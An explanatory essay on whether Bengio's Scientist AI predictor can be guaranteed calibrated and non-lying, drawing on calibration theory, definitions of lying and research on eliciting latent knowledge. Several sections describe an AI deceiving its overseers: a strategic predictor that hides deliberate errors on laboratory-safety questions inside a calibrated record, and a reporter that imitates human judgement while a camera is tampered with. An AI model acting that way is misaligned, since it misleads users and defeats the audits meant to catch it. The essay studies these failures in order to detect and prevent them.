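# Guarantees that an AI predictor is calibrated and does not lie when it is confident

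## Predictors, calibration and lying: the terms of the claim

Some researchers claim that an AI trained only to predict can be built so that, with enough data and computation, its confident answers can be trusted. The best-known of them is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, who founded the nonprofit LawZero to build such a system. A predictor takes a statement and returns a probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also compute probabilities, but of which words come next in a text, so they can give a high probability to a false sentence that people often write.

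The wording of the claim has grown stronger over the years. In an early version, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio claimed only that assurances about safety should grow with computational resources. In slides of 2 October 2025 for a reading group at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, Bengio (2025, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*) called a sufficiently capable system of this kind "epistemically correct", meaning that "When it issues a high-confidence claim, it is trustworthy." In a talk published that November, Bengio (2025, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*) said that when the AI makes a high-confidence claim that something is true or false, "it does not lie". He added that this holds asymptotically, as data and computation increase, and that the system might still know things it does not tell.

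"Cautious" then replaced "correct". The new word appears in the title of a workshop talk by Bengio (2025), *Technical safeguards from epistemically cautious AI*, and again in the fullest statement of the claim, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper by Bengio and colleagues published in June 2026 and revised in July. "Epistemically correct" describes every confident answer the system gives, whereas epistemic caution, as the 2026 paper uses the term, means that the proportion of questions on which the predictor is confident without warrant becomes vanishingly small as training continues. In its press release for the paper, LawZero (2026) described the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and listed one-off honest mistakes among the things the argument leaves out.

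### The design in outline

LawZero calls the design Scientist AI. A statement enters the training data as a fact only if a direct measurement, an executed computation or a proof supports it. Everything else enters as a communication act, a record that some source said it. The predictor learns from this data to assign probabilities to statements, including latent statements, whose truth nobody has observed. A companion network, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might explain the matter at hand, and the predictor estimates how probable each one is. Training is meant to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never selects a predictor for the effects its answers would have on the world. Ordinary, auditable code surrounds the predictor and contains a guardrail. LawZero gives a toy case in which a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin.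 The predictor puts the chance at 55%. The guardrail then uses the predictor again to estimate how likely a listed harm is if the user sees that figure and if the user sees nothing. The estimate if the user sees the figure is 30%, which is far too high for a toxin, so the system abstains and returns "no prediction" instead of a number.

### What the predictor is supposed to report

The target of this training is a posterior. Bayesian reasoning starts from a prior, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data are seen. It then updates the prior by Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of each hypothesis proportional to its old probability times the probability it assigned to the observed data. The result after n records is the posterior P_n.

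Suppose a prior allows two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair or that it lands heads 80% of the time, and gives each a probability of one half. The coin is then tossed four times and lands heads every time. The probability of this result is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, if the coin is fair and 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, if it is biased. The posterior probability that the coin is biased is therefore 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.0625), or about 87%. The chance of heads on the next toss is the average of the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, which is 0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.5, or about 76%. The prior and the data fully determine these numbers. The 2026 paper's intended prior covers every scientific theory expressible in language and code. Nobody can do the calculation exactly for a prior that large, so the predictor is a neural network trained to approximate the result.

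Calibration is a different property, which compares the predictor's probabilities with what is true. A predictor is calibrated if about 90% of the statements to which it gives 90% are true, and likewise for every other value. A single answer cannot show whether a predictor is calibrated. If it does rain in Montreal on that New Year's Day, the forecast of 0.05 may still have been a good one. Checking it requires many 5% forecasts, about 5% of which should be followed by rain.

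What would make a forecaster report the number it actually holds? The usual device is a proper scoring rule, a way of marking forecasts under which the best expected mark goes to whoever reports their own probability. (The rule is strictly proper if no other report does equally well.) The squared-error score is the simplest. The outcome counts as 1 if the statement turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, and the penalty is the squared distance between report and outcome. Take a forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance and reports some number q. The penalty is (1 − q)² with probability 0.7 and q² with probability 0.3, so the expected penalty is

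0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The first term is zero only at q = 0.7. The average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9, and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Some plausible-looking rules reward exaggeration instead. If the penalty is the plain distance between report and outcome, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

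The calculation assumes that the forecaster's report has no influence on the rain. Otherwise, the forecaster could also improve their score by influencing the rain. The rule rewards reporting a belief faithfully, whether or not the belief is accurate. Someone who sincerely believes the chance of rain is 70%, when it rains on three days in ten, still expects to score best by reporting 70%. Correcting the belief itself takes repeated scoring against real outcomes.

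### What "in the limit" adds

Bengio qualifies the claim as holding asymptotically, which means that the share of questions on which the predictor is confident without warrant converges to zero as training continues. For any tolerance, however small, there is a point in training after which the share stays within it. If the share after t units of training is 1/t, it falls to 1% at t = 100. If it is 1/log₁₀ t, it is still 10% at ten billion units and reaches 1% only at 10¹⁰⁰. The share could also stay at one half for the first trillion units and then fall in proportion to 1/t. It converges to zero in all three cases. An asymptotic guarantee doesn't specify how quickly the share converges, so by itself it puts no bound on the share for any system whose training has ended.

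More computation and more data also have different limits. More computation on the same records brings the predictor closer to P_n. With four heads in the data, a predictor with unlimited computing power will reach 87% and stay there. Only more data can move the posterior, and whether it moves toward the truth depends on the truth being among the hypotheses. If the coin in the example actually lands heads 60% of the time, neither hypothesis is correct, yet after 100 tosses with 60 heads, Bayes' rule favours the fair coin by about 4,700 to 1. The posterior then assigns almost all its probability to a false hypothesis, and so will a predictor that matches it perfectly. This case, in which none of the hypotheses the prior allows is correct, is called misspecification.

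### Four ways of being wrong

Whether such a predictor has lied depends on what "lied" means. People conflate at least four different faults when they complain that an AI "got it wrong" or "lied".

The first fault is a false statement, judged against the facts. An answer of 60% is never simply false, but a confident answer, one within a set distance of 0 or 1, is close to a plain assertion and can be wrong in a similar way. The second is miscalibration, a mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across many answers. The third is a report that differs from what the speaker believes, and the fourth is a report meant to mislead.

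The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as stating to someone else what one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. The statement need not actually be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner named Ibbieta sends his interrogators to the cemetery to look for a comrade he thinks is hiding somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there. By this definition, Ibbieta lied even though what he said was true. Someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood has not lied.

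Deception, on the traditional definition, means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. It differs from lying in two respects that matter for predictors. First, deception has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Second, it doesn't require an untruthful statement, because true statements and silence can also deceive. For example, a woman who is asked whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her reply is true, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, when in fact she went out with him the night before.

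Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires the aim of being believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several accounts on which a person lies just by asserting something they do not believe. They are meant to cover cases such as the guilty witness who says "I did not do it" when everyone in court knows that he did. On these accounts the third fault is already lying, while the traditional account also requires the aim of being believed, which brings lying close to the fourth fault.

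The definitions mention beliefs and intentions, and it is not obvious that a neural network has any. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains that his argument concerns only observable outputs and the training behind them, so it does not depend on whether a network has them. When he writes that AI systems "seek" or "try", he is using the verbs as shorthand for a mechanism.

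*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses similar formal definitions of belief, intention and deception, which refer only to an agent's behaviour. The definitions use structural causal games, which are diagrams of which variables in a strategic situation influence which others. An agent intends to cause an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so that it would have been willing to switch if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, a defender is usually strong but occasionally weak, and the attacker cannot see which. The defender's best policy is always to stand its ground, so as to look strong. If the attacker's choice were fixed at "do not attack", the defender would adopt the honest policy of retreating when weak. The bluff is therefore intentional, and this can be shown without examining the defender's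 internal workings. Adding this notion of intention to the philosophers' definition gives a test for deception that can be applied to a machine. The machine deceives a listener if it causes the listener to believe something false, does not act as if it believes that itself, and would have answered differently if the listener had been going to believe the falsehood regardless.

### The sense of "honest" in the 2026 paper

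The 2026 paper's standard of honesty is the posterior, which does not exactly match any of these senses. P_n counts as honest because it has no reporting policy separate from its probabilities and no objective beyond them. The prior, data and hypotheses determine each answer, and the answer's effect on the reader plays no part. The paper explicitly allows that P_n may be uncertain or mistaken when data are short or the model is misspecified, so the posterior that is sure of a fair coin is honest by this standard.

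The guarantee therefore does not cover the first fault unless the data and the prior are good enough to make the posterior right. It covers the second on a similar condition, because a posterior is calibrated on average if the world is of a kind the prior makes likely, and can be badly miscalibrated if not. The paper addresses the fourth fault, the aim to mislead, with a separate argument about how training selects predictors and how rare dangerous ones are.

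The third fault is the closest to the ordinary meaning of lying, but the paper compares the predictor's answer with P_n, whereas the ordinary notion compares a statement with what the speaker believes. The two comparisons will usually agree for a system that has converged, but they can differ. A network might carry an internal representation that conflicts with its answer and still pass as long as the answer matches the posterior, much as Ibbieta's statement would pass a check against the map. The paper acknowledges a version of this, in which hidden layers can hold deductions that never reach the output, and does not count it as a failure of caution.

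The same gap affects the remark that the system may withhold what it knows but will not lie. On the traditional definition, lying requires a statement, so an abstention that works as silence is not a lie, even if it leaves someone uninformed. An answer of "unknown" is harder to classify. It is harmless if the user takes it to mean only that the system offers no confident answer, but it is untruthful in the plain third sense if the user takes it to mean that the system has no information on the matter when it does. Bengio recommends not taking an action if the AI is unsure whether it is harmful. This advice avoids the problem on questions of harm because it does not depend on what "unknown" means.

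## Stating the guarantee: what calibration rules out and what it permits

Promising calibration is the simplest way to turn "its confident answers can be trusted" into a claim that someone could check. That promise rules out the kind of overconfidence Philip Tetlock found when he studied two decades of pundits' predictions. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) recounts that the optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came about only 15% of the time. But some very poor predictors can still be calibrated.

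### Calibrated and uninformative

Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day, which is the overall frequency of rain (the base rate). Foster and Hart (2023) use this pair in *Calibeating* to show that very different forecasts can both be perfectly calibrated. The second forecaster is calibrated because it rains on exactly half of the days. A third forecaster says 90% before wet days and 10% before dry ones. These forecasts are miscalibrated, because it always rains on the 90% days, but they are far more useful than a constant 50%.

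The squared-error score ranks the three forecasters sensibly, with average penalties of 0, 0.25 and 0.01. It is the sum of a calibration score, which measures how far forecasts are from observed frequencies, and a refinement score, which measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. The base-rate forecaster's 0.25 comes entirely from refinement, and the third forecaster's 0.01 entirely from calibration. Foster and Hart conclude that anyone looking for expertise should use the whole score.

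A forecaster that always says 50% is never confident, so it trivially satisfies any guarantee about confident answers. Giving the same forecast every time is more dangerous when the base rate is close to 0 or 1. If one request in a hundred would lead to harm, a guardrail that assigns every request a 1% risk is calibrated and always confident, but it never identifies a harmful request.

A calibrated answer is an average over all the questions the predictor cannot tell apart. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a predictor that assigns a coin a 50% chance of heads, either because it has learned that the coin is fair or because it cannot distinguish two coins with opposite biases. The paper proposes training the predictor on pairs of independent answers to the same question, with one answer given as input while it predicts the other. If the coin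 is known to be fair, a first toss of heads does not change the forecast. If the coin may land heads either 80% or 20% of the time, a first toss of heads should raise the forecast for the next toss from 50% to 68%, and the size of the increase measures how much of the uncertainty came from not knowing which coin it was. This helps with coins and other repeatable processes. For a statement that is simply true or false, the second answer would repeat the first, so the method only returns the uncertainty the predictor had already stated.

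### Calibrated and strategic

A predictor can also be well informed, calibrated and dangerous. Suppose it gives 10,000 answers at 99% and 100 of them are false, as calibration allows. An honest predictor's errors fall wherever its evidence happened to point the wrong way. A strategic predictor answers correctly everywhere else and places all 100 errors where they serve a purpose, for instance on questions about whether a laboratory procedure is safe. If 200 of the questions are of that kind, and the honest predictor's errors are spread evenly, the two records look like this:

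| Answers given at 99% | Number | False (honest) | False (strategic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of laboratory procedures | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 98 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

A calibration test uses only the bottom row. The squared-error score, which showed the weakness of the base-rate forecaster, doesn't distinguish these two predictors. The penalty is 0.0001 for each true answer and 0.9801 for each false one, so both predictors average 0.0099. The same is true of any score that adds up penalties based only on the stated probability and the outcome.

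But clustered errors don't prove that a predictor is strategic. If a widely copied handbook is wrong about one procedure, an honest predictor might make 100 errors on that procedure alone. Bengio and colleagues list calibration separately from being non-strategic when they define an honest predictor as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", and they say that measures of honesty have to go beyond average calibration.

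### Foster and Vohra's theorem

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the weather. If the forecaster cannot randomise, Nature can send rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster can randomise, and Nature has to settle the day's weather without seeing the draw, the forecaster can bring the stated probabilities as close as they like to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather does. This can take very little randomness. According to *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022), a procedure that Foster published in 1999 mixes only two neighbouring forecasts at a time.

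Several journals rejected the paper without review, saying that the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear. Hart (2022) tells this story in *Calibrated Forecasts* and writes out a short proof that he first gave in 1995. Calibration is easy if the forecaster knows the strategy by which Nature picks the weather, even if that strategy involves chance. Each day the forecaster works out the chance of rain and announces it, rounded to the nearest 10%. On days with a forecast of 70%, the chance was therefore between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, luck should shift the observed frequency by at most another 5 points, so it ends up within 10 points of the forecast.

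In reality the forecaster doesn't know Nature's strategy. But there are only eleven possible forecasts and a fixed number of days, so each side has finitely many strategies and John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. It implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to each of Nature's strategies, then a single randomised strategy guarantees an equally good result against all of them. This inference is valid here because the game is finite and both sides can randomise. It isn't valid in general; for example, every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of all children.

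The proof shows that such a strategy exists without constructing it, though others have given explicit procedures. It also shows that N³ days are enough to bring the average gap between forecast and frequency down to 1/N, which means 1,000 days for a gap of 10 points and a million days for a gap of one point. Fewer days may be enough, but Hart cites a lower bound by Qiao and Valiant which implies that guaranteeing a gap of one point takes at least about 17,000 days, ignoring constant factors. Researchers are still narrowing this range. Under the classical bound, the total error over T days grows at most as T^(2/3). An earlier proof improved on this exponent without specifying by how much, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) examines how far it can fall.

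The forecaster in the proof knows no meteorology. In their 2011 retrospective, Foster and Vohra conclude that calibration cannot distinguish this forecaster from one who knows the true chances. They also report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that extends this result to other tests. If a test ends after a finite number of forecasts and very probably passes a forecaster who knows the true chances, some ignorant forecaster will pass it just as reliably. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones.

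There are ways around these results. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which may take vastly more computing power than running the test. If one of two forecasters is informed, a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein can identify which one. Most importantly for AI predictors, the ignorant strategy relies on seeing each outcome before making the next forecast. A predictor cannot use it if its training has ended and it receives no information about how its answers turned out. The theorem is therefore mainly a reason for caution about track records, and it applies most directly to systems that keep adjusting to their results.

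### Calibration within groups

An obvious repair is to check calibration on parts of the record as well as the whole. Foster and Vohra consider weather that repeats two dry days and two wet days forever, with a forecaster who always says 50%. The forecasts match the frequencies overall, on odd days and on even days, but they fail on days that follow two dry days, because it rains on all of them. Even with more checks, calibration doesn't prove knowledge. Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that, for any countable list of such checks, including the list of all those a computer program could carry out, some procedure eventually passes them all on any sequence. The checks do limit where errors can collect, which is what matters with the strategic predictor.

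Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, turned this idea into a goal for training, which they call multicalibration. Their concern was fairness. A lender that gives every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan is calibrated, but it harms the members who would certainly repay. Multicalibration starts from a named class C of groups. For every group S in C and every probability v, it requires that

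|(average true probability among members of S who were given v) − v| ≤ α,

where α is the tolerance. (The formal definition exempts a small fraction of each group, to allow for values that the predictor rarely gives.) The groups may overlap, but each must make up at least a share γ of the population, and a computation of limited complexity must be able to recognise its members from the information available when the prediction is made. Without that last condition nobody could meet the standard, since every predictor that makes mistakes fails on the group consisting of its own mistakes.

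Suppose C contains the group "questions about the safety of laboratory procedures". This group makes up 2% of the 10,000 questions, so the calibration requirement applies to it as long as γ is no larger than 0.02. In this group, only half of the strategic predictor's 99%-confidence answers are true. The 49-point gap exceeds any reasonable tolerance, so the predictor fails the requirement.

The errors are much easier to miss if nobody named that group. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, so that 99% answers may be false up to 6% of the time. A larger group containing all 100 errors then exceeds the tolerance only if it has fewer than 1,667 members. If the narrowest group in C that covers them is "chemistry", with 5,000 questions, the error rate there is 2% and the predictor passes. The errors could also follow a pattern that no group in C captures, such as a particular combination of wording and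 topic. A strategic predictor may also need only 12 well-chosen false answers, which it can give even within the named group of 200 without exceeding the tolerance.

Naming more groups takes little extra data but a lot of computation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that repeatedly finds a group on which the predictor is off and corrects it. Up to a constant factor, the number of labelled examples that suffices is

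log|C| / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5).

Going from a million groups to a trillion only doubles the bound on the number of examples, but it multiplies the algorithm's running time by a million. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm that works for arbitrary classes needs time that grows as some power of the number of groups. A guarantee about 99% answers means little at a tolerance of α = 0.1, but tightening α to 0.01 multiplies the bound on examples by about 316,000. Multicalibration sacrifices little accuracy, since for any predictor there is a multicalibrated one whose average squared error is at most 6α higher.

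### Outcome indistinguishability

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines a family of standards in terms of testers instead of groups. A tester receives a question together with either the real outcome or a simulated one, drawn by tossing a coin weighted with the predictor's probability. The predictor meets the standard if, for every tester in a named class, the chance that the tester outputs "yes" differs by at most ε between real and simulated outcomes.

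The standard becomes more demanding as testers get more access. In Dwork and colleagues' example, a medical board audits a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. At the first level, the board sees only patients' files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's prediction for each patient. At the third, it can query the program about any patient, including invented ones. At the fourth, it can read the code.

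The second level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, because every group can be converted into a tester and every tester into groups. For the strategic predictor, the relevant tester outputs "yes" whenever the question concerns laboratory safety and the statement is false. It outputs "yes" for 100 questions in 10,000 with real outcomes, but for only about 2 with outcomes simulated from the predictor's 99% answers. The difference is 0.98 percentage points, so the predictor fails this test only if ε is below 0.0098. Detecting harm concentrated in a small group therefore requires a very small ε.

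At the first two levels, a small ε is practical because the predictor's size needs to grow only in proportion to 1/ε². At the third level, the known construction multiplies the size by the number of queries raised to a power of order 1/ε². For an ε of 0.01, that exponent is around 10,000. Dwork and colleagues also show that some steep growth is unavoidable if a well-studied counting problem on networks is as hard as it seems. They conclude from the gap between the levels that auditors should at least be able to query a system, since querying allows much stronger tests than records of past predictions do.

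Passing the tests doesn't make a predictor correct. Suppose half the statements in a set are true, and no efficient computation can tell which. A predictor that assigns 50% to each one passes every efficient test. Dwork and colleagues point out that their constructions can produce an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect.

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability both compare answers with outcomes, which nobody has for latent statements. The 2026 paper instead compares answers with the posterior P_n, which requires no outcomes. Suppose P_n gives 30% to each of the 100 false statements that the strategic predictor puts at 99%. All 100 answers then count as unwarranted, without anyone having to name a group in advance. An honest predictor whose errors match those of P_n has no unwarranted answers. But nobody can calculate P_n, and the unwarranted answers are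 only 1% of the total, which an asymptotic guarantee permits at any finite stage of training.

### A checklist for a stated guarantee

1. Compared with what? The standard may be actual outcomes, a class of tests or a posterior. Bengio and colleagues, who use a posterior, leave open whether a finite dataset contains enough information for it to recognise the relevant hazards. An assurance that a Bayesian predictor expects to be calibrated is weaker still, since such a predictor expects this even when its prior is bad.

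2. Averaged over which questions? If one question in a thousand concerns safety, a predictor can be wrong about all of them and still have an error rate of 0.1%. Put the same predictor in a laboratory where half the questions concern safety, and the rate is 50%. A guarantee should state the query distribution it assumes, along with any groups for which it holds separately and the smallest size of group it covers.

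3. At what confidence? Among 10,000 answers, calibration allows 100 errors at 99% and one at 99.99%. The tolerance has to be small compared with the error rate that the stated confidence implies. It also matters how often the predictor is confident, since one that always abstains makes no confident errors.

4. After how much training? Hart's proof gives a figure, a million forecasts for an average gap of one point, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a formula for the number of examples. Bengio and colleagues give no such figure for accuracy. They leave corrections for finite data and computation outside the scope of their paper and rely on conservative margins and abstention to absorb the remaining error.

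## Setting the training target: what is true versus what people say

Suppose a popular health claim is false, but 95% of the web pages that discuss it repeat it. A language model trained on those pages will give the false version a probability of about 95% when completing a sentence about it. That number is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of what people write, but badly wrong as the probability that the claim is true. Training on more text of the same kind would not correct the error, because it would only make the model's estimate of what people write more precise.

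In the summary of an April 2026 interview with Bengio, the podcast host Rob Wiblin describes Scientist AI as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?" This is difficult because almost all the available data consist of things humans have said.

### Sorting the records

The remedy in the 2026 paper starts by dividing the data into facts, which are backed by measurement, computation or proof, and communication acts, which record what a source said, where and when. In an example from LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, "Newton has an apple" is phrased as a fact, while "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666" is a communication act.

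The sentence "Newton said he had an apple" is true if he said it, whether or not he had one. Bayes' rule treats everything in the data as certain, so the data should contain only true sentences. Converting statements into records of who said them also works for text that claims nothing, such as "Hello!", and for contested claims. Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true at all, but a given person either said it or didn't. However, the accuracy argument covers only statements that are determinately true or false, and Bengio and colleagues say that nothing guarantees convergence to the moral truth.

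Labeling a false claim as a fact is a much worse error than labeling a sound measurement as a communication act. The false claim gets a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. With the mislabeled measurement, the predictor loses some information because it treats the measurement as one more claim. The design therefore labels a record as a communication act by default. In his 2025 talk, Bengio put even the claims in scientific papers in that category.

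The published examples are less strict. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among factual statements, although people inferred it from many studies rather than measuring it directly or proving it. Bengio and colleagues treat "The Earth orbits the Sun" the same way, and let the designers of the sorting process classify some scientific statements as factual. Someone therefore has to decide which conclusions are secure enough to count as facts, and the predictor cannot correct those decisions afterwards.

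### The latent statement behind each report

Outside mathematics and the experimental sciences, nearly every record is a communication act. A predictor trained only on such records would mostly practise predicting who says what, and might never learn to use the factual form on those subjects. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that, whenever a query involves a source asserting x, the latent statements that explain the assertion include "x is true". They can also include other explanations, such as that the author had something to sell.

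Suppose that 30% of the compounds in some class work, and that a source asserts that a compound works with probability 0.8 if it does and 0.3 if it doesn't. Before any report, the probability that the source will assert it is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45.

The case in which the compound works contributes 0.24 of the 0.45 probability that the report appears. Once the report appears, the probability that the compound works is therefore 0.24 / 0.45, or 53%. A second, independent report multiplies the 0.24 by 0.8 and the remaining 0.21 by 0.3, which gives 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.063), or 75%. But if the second source copies the first, its report would have appeared whether or not the compound works, so both terms are multiplied by 1 and the probability stays at 53%.

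| Records so far | Chance that the compound works | Chance that the next independent source says it works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 45% |
| One report | 53% | 57% |
| One report and a copy of it | 53% | 57% |
| Two independent reports | 75% | 68% |
| Ten independent reports | 99.99% | 80% |

A good model of text would learn the right-hand column. Either column can have the higher number. Suppose sources like good news so much that they have a 0.8 probability of saying a compound works if it does, and a 0.75 probability of saying so if it doesn't. Ten independent reports that it works then raise the chance that it does to only 45%, while the chance that the next source says it works is 77%.

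A user who asks whether the compound works should get the answer in the middle column, and a user who asks what someone would write should get the one in the right-hand column, which Bengio says is what a language model would give. Bengio and colleagues argue that the sorting adds information to the text and removes none, so a predictor that fits its target well could in principle still reproduce ordinary next-word predictions, but they have not tested this.

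### The Explainer

There are too many latent statements to consider all of them for every query, so the Explainer proposes a small set of relevant ones, sometimes with a structure such as a chain of reasoning.

Suppose the query is whether an independent laboratory will report that the compound works, given one earlier report. The Explainer proposes the latent statement "the compound works". The predictor assigns it a probability of 53%, and the system draws "true" or "false" with that probability. The predictor then answers the original query assuming the draw is correct, which gives 80% after "true" and 30% after "false". Averaged over many draws, the answer is 57%. The system can return the proposed statements with this number so readers can inspect the reasoning.

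The same procedure lets the predictor learn about things nobody has observed. If the training data show that the laboratory did report success, a prediction above 57% scores better on the objective. Training then adjusts all three numbers used to compute the average, including the 53% for the latent statement. Training directly on the observed records, without latent statements, would never adjust the 53%.

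The system can be overconfident when the Explainer omits a relevant explanation. If there is an even chance that the second of two reports is a copy of the first, the probability that the compound works is 61%. But if the Explainer never proposes "the second source copied the first", the calculation treats the reports as independent and gives 75%. With ten reports, nine of them copies, the same omission gives 99.99% when the correct answer is 53%. The requirement covers only the statement "x is true", so whether the system accounts for copying depends on how good the Explainer is. The posterior does account for copying, so an objective that penalises departures from it should push the system to do the same.

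### An objective with a single minimum

Next-word training loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of text. Bengio and colleagues want an objective J whose only minimum is the posterior, P_n. J(Q) must be zero if the predictor Q gives the same answer as P_n to every query in a fixed family, and positive otherwise. If a predictor reported how often people assert a claim instead of the probability that the claim is true, J could then still be lowered.

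The paper states this as a property J must have and gives no formula. J cannot directly measure the distance to P_n, since nobody can compute P_n. Bengio and colleagues list what the sorting process must achieve but say they provide no completed algorithm for it. They define the Explainer by its role and do not say how to train it. The paper therefore does not give enough detail to build the system, even if all its arguments are correct.

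The paper does indicate that removing inconsistencies should drive training. Suppose the predictor gives "the compound works" a probability of 53%, and gives a report 80% if the compound works and 30% if it doesn't. These numbers imply a probability of about 57% for the report, so also giving it 70% would be inconsistent. A training objective can penalise this inconsistency without information about whether the compound works.

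But consistency does not determine what a latent statement means. Suppose nobody has measured any of the compounds, and we swap the labels "works" and "doesn't work". The prior that a compound works is now 70%, and sources assert that it works with probability 0.3 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. Every possible series of reports is as probable as before, but two independent reports that a compound works now lower the chance that it does to 25%, instead of raising it to 75%. Reports alone cannot distinguish the two versions, but measurements of some of the compounds can, and so can a prior that sources are right more often than not.

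A predictor has what the paper calls semantic coverage if it never confidently excludes the intended reading of a statement unless the data rule that reading out. Suppose "the compound works" could equally well refer to mice, where the probability is 95%, or to people, where it is 20%. Giving both readings equal weight yields about 58%. A predictor that assumed mice without saying so would answer 95% and badly mislead a user who meant people. Bengio and colleagues assume, with informal arguments as support, that enough sorted data and computation will produce semantic coverage.

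### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a much-discussed reason to doubt that assumption. It describes an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the camera feed and a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the footage would look fine. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the swap or the tampering somewhere in its computation. The problem is how to get it to report what it represents.

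The natural approach is to add a "reporter", a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and to train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into an answer. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. As long as the human labels are right, both give the same answers on every training question and so have the same loss. They differ only when a theft would fool the person watching, which is when the answer matters most. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does.

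Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. They do not claim that training will produce the human simulator, only that it plausibly could. Many proposed fixes fail this standard. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a human would consider possible, so its answers vary as required but reveal nothing about the tampering.

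In Scientist AI, the corresponding failure is a predictor that interprets "the compound works" as "a competent reader of the evidence would conclude that the compound works". Unlike the exchanged labels, this interpretation also agrees with the measurements, because competent readers accept them. It differs from the truth where the records support a conclusion that no human reader would reach.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the objection into a theorem. They model training as a diagram of causes and effects. In their example, an AI answers questions about weather reports that contain temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. The developers cannot observe the sunshine either, so no feedback can depend on it directly. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest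 system, even if all the feedback is correct. They say that their results apply to non-agentic systems and name Scientist AI; Ward is also an author of the Scientist AI paper.

The theorem rules out certainty of an honest result but doesn't establish how likely one is. It also doesn't cover strategies that inspect the network's internals. An objective minimized only by P_n would distinguish the two reporters wherever their answers differ. For Scientist AI, the theorem is therefore mainly relevant to whether anyone can build such an objective from what humans can observe.

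### Compression and explicit reasoning

Bengio and colleagues reply that a model should learn the plain reading, on which a statement is about the world, because it explains more of the data with a shorter description. What people believe usually depends on how the world is, so a single fact about a compound can account for reports by many authors in many languages. That fact also has to be consistent with measurements and with whatever it implies, and statements that contradict it have to be false. People can contradict one another, so a model that starts from what they say has to account for each context separately. The same words name both the latent statement and the content of the reports, so a system under pressure to compress its data should learn one shared meaning for them. A hidden second meaning would need a longer description, so the system should learn it only if it fits the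 data better by enough to make up for the added length.

The strength of this reply depends on which reading has the shorter description. Suppose the prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its description. If the human-simulator reading is 20 bits longer than the plain one, it starts out about a million times less probable. Bayes' rule changes that ratio only through records to which the two readings assign different probabilities. Without such records, the ratio stays the same however much data arrives, so if the human-simulator reading is instead 20 bits shorter, it stays about a million times more probable.

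It is an open question which reading is shorter. A predictor of communication acts already needs a detailed model of how people reach their conclusions, so simulating a human reader may add little length. But "what people would conclude" is compact only where people agree. The reply is therefore most convincing on subjects with many measurements and many independent sources, and least convincing where everyone makes the same mistake and nobody has taken a measurement that would expose it.

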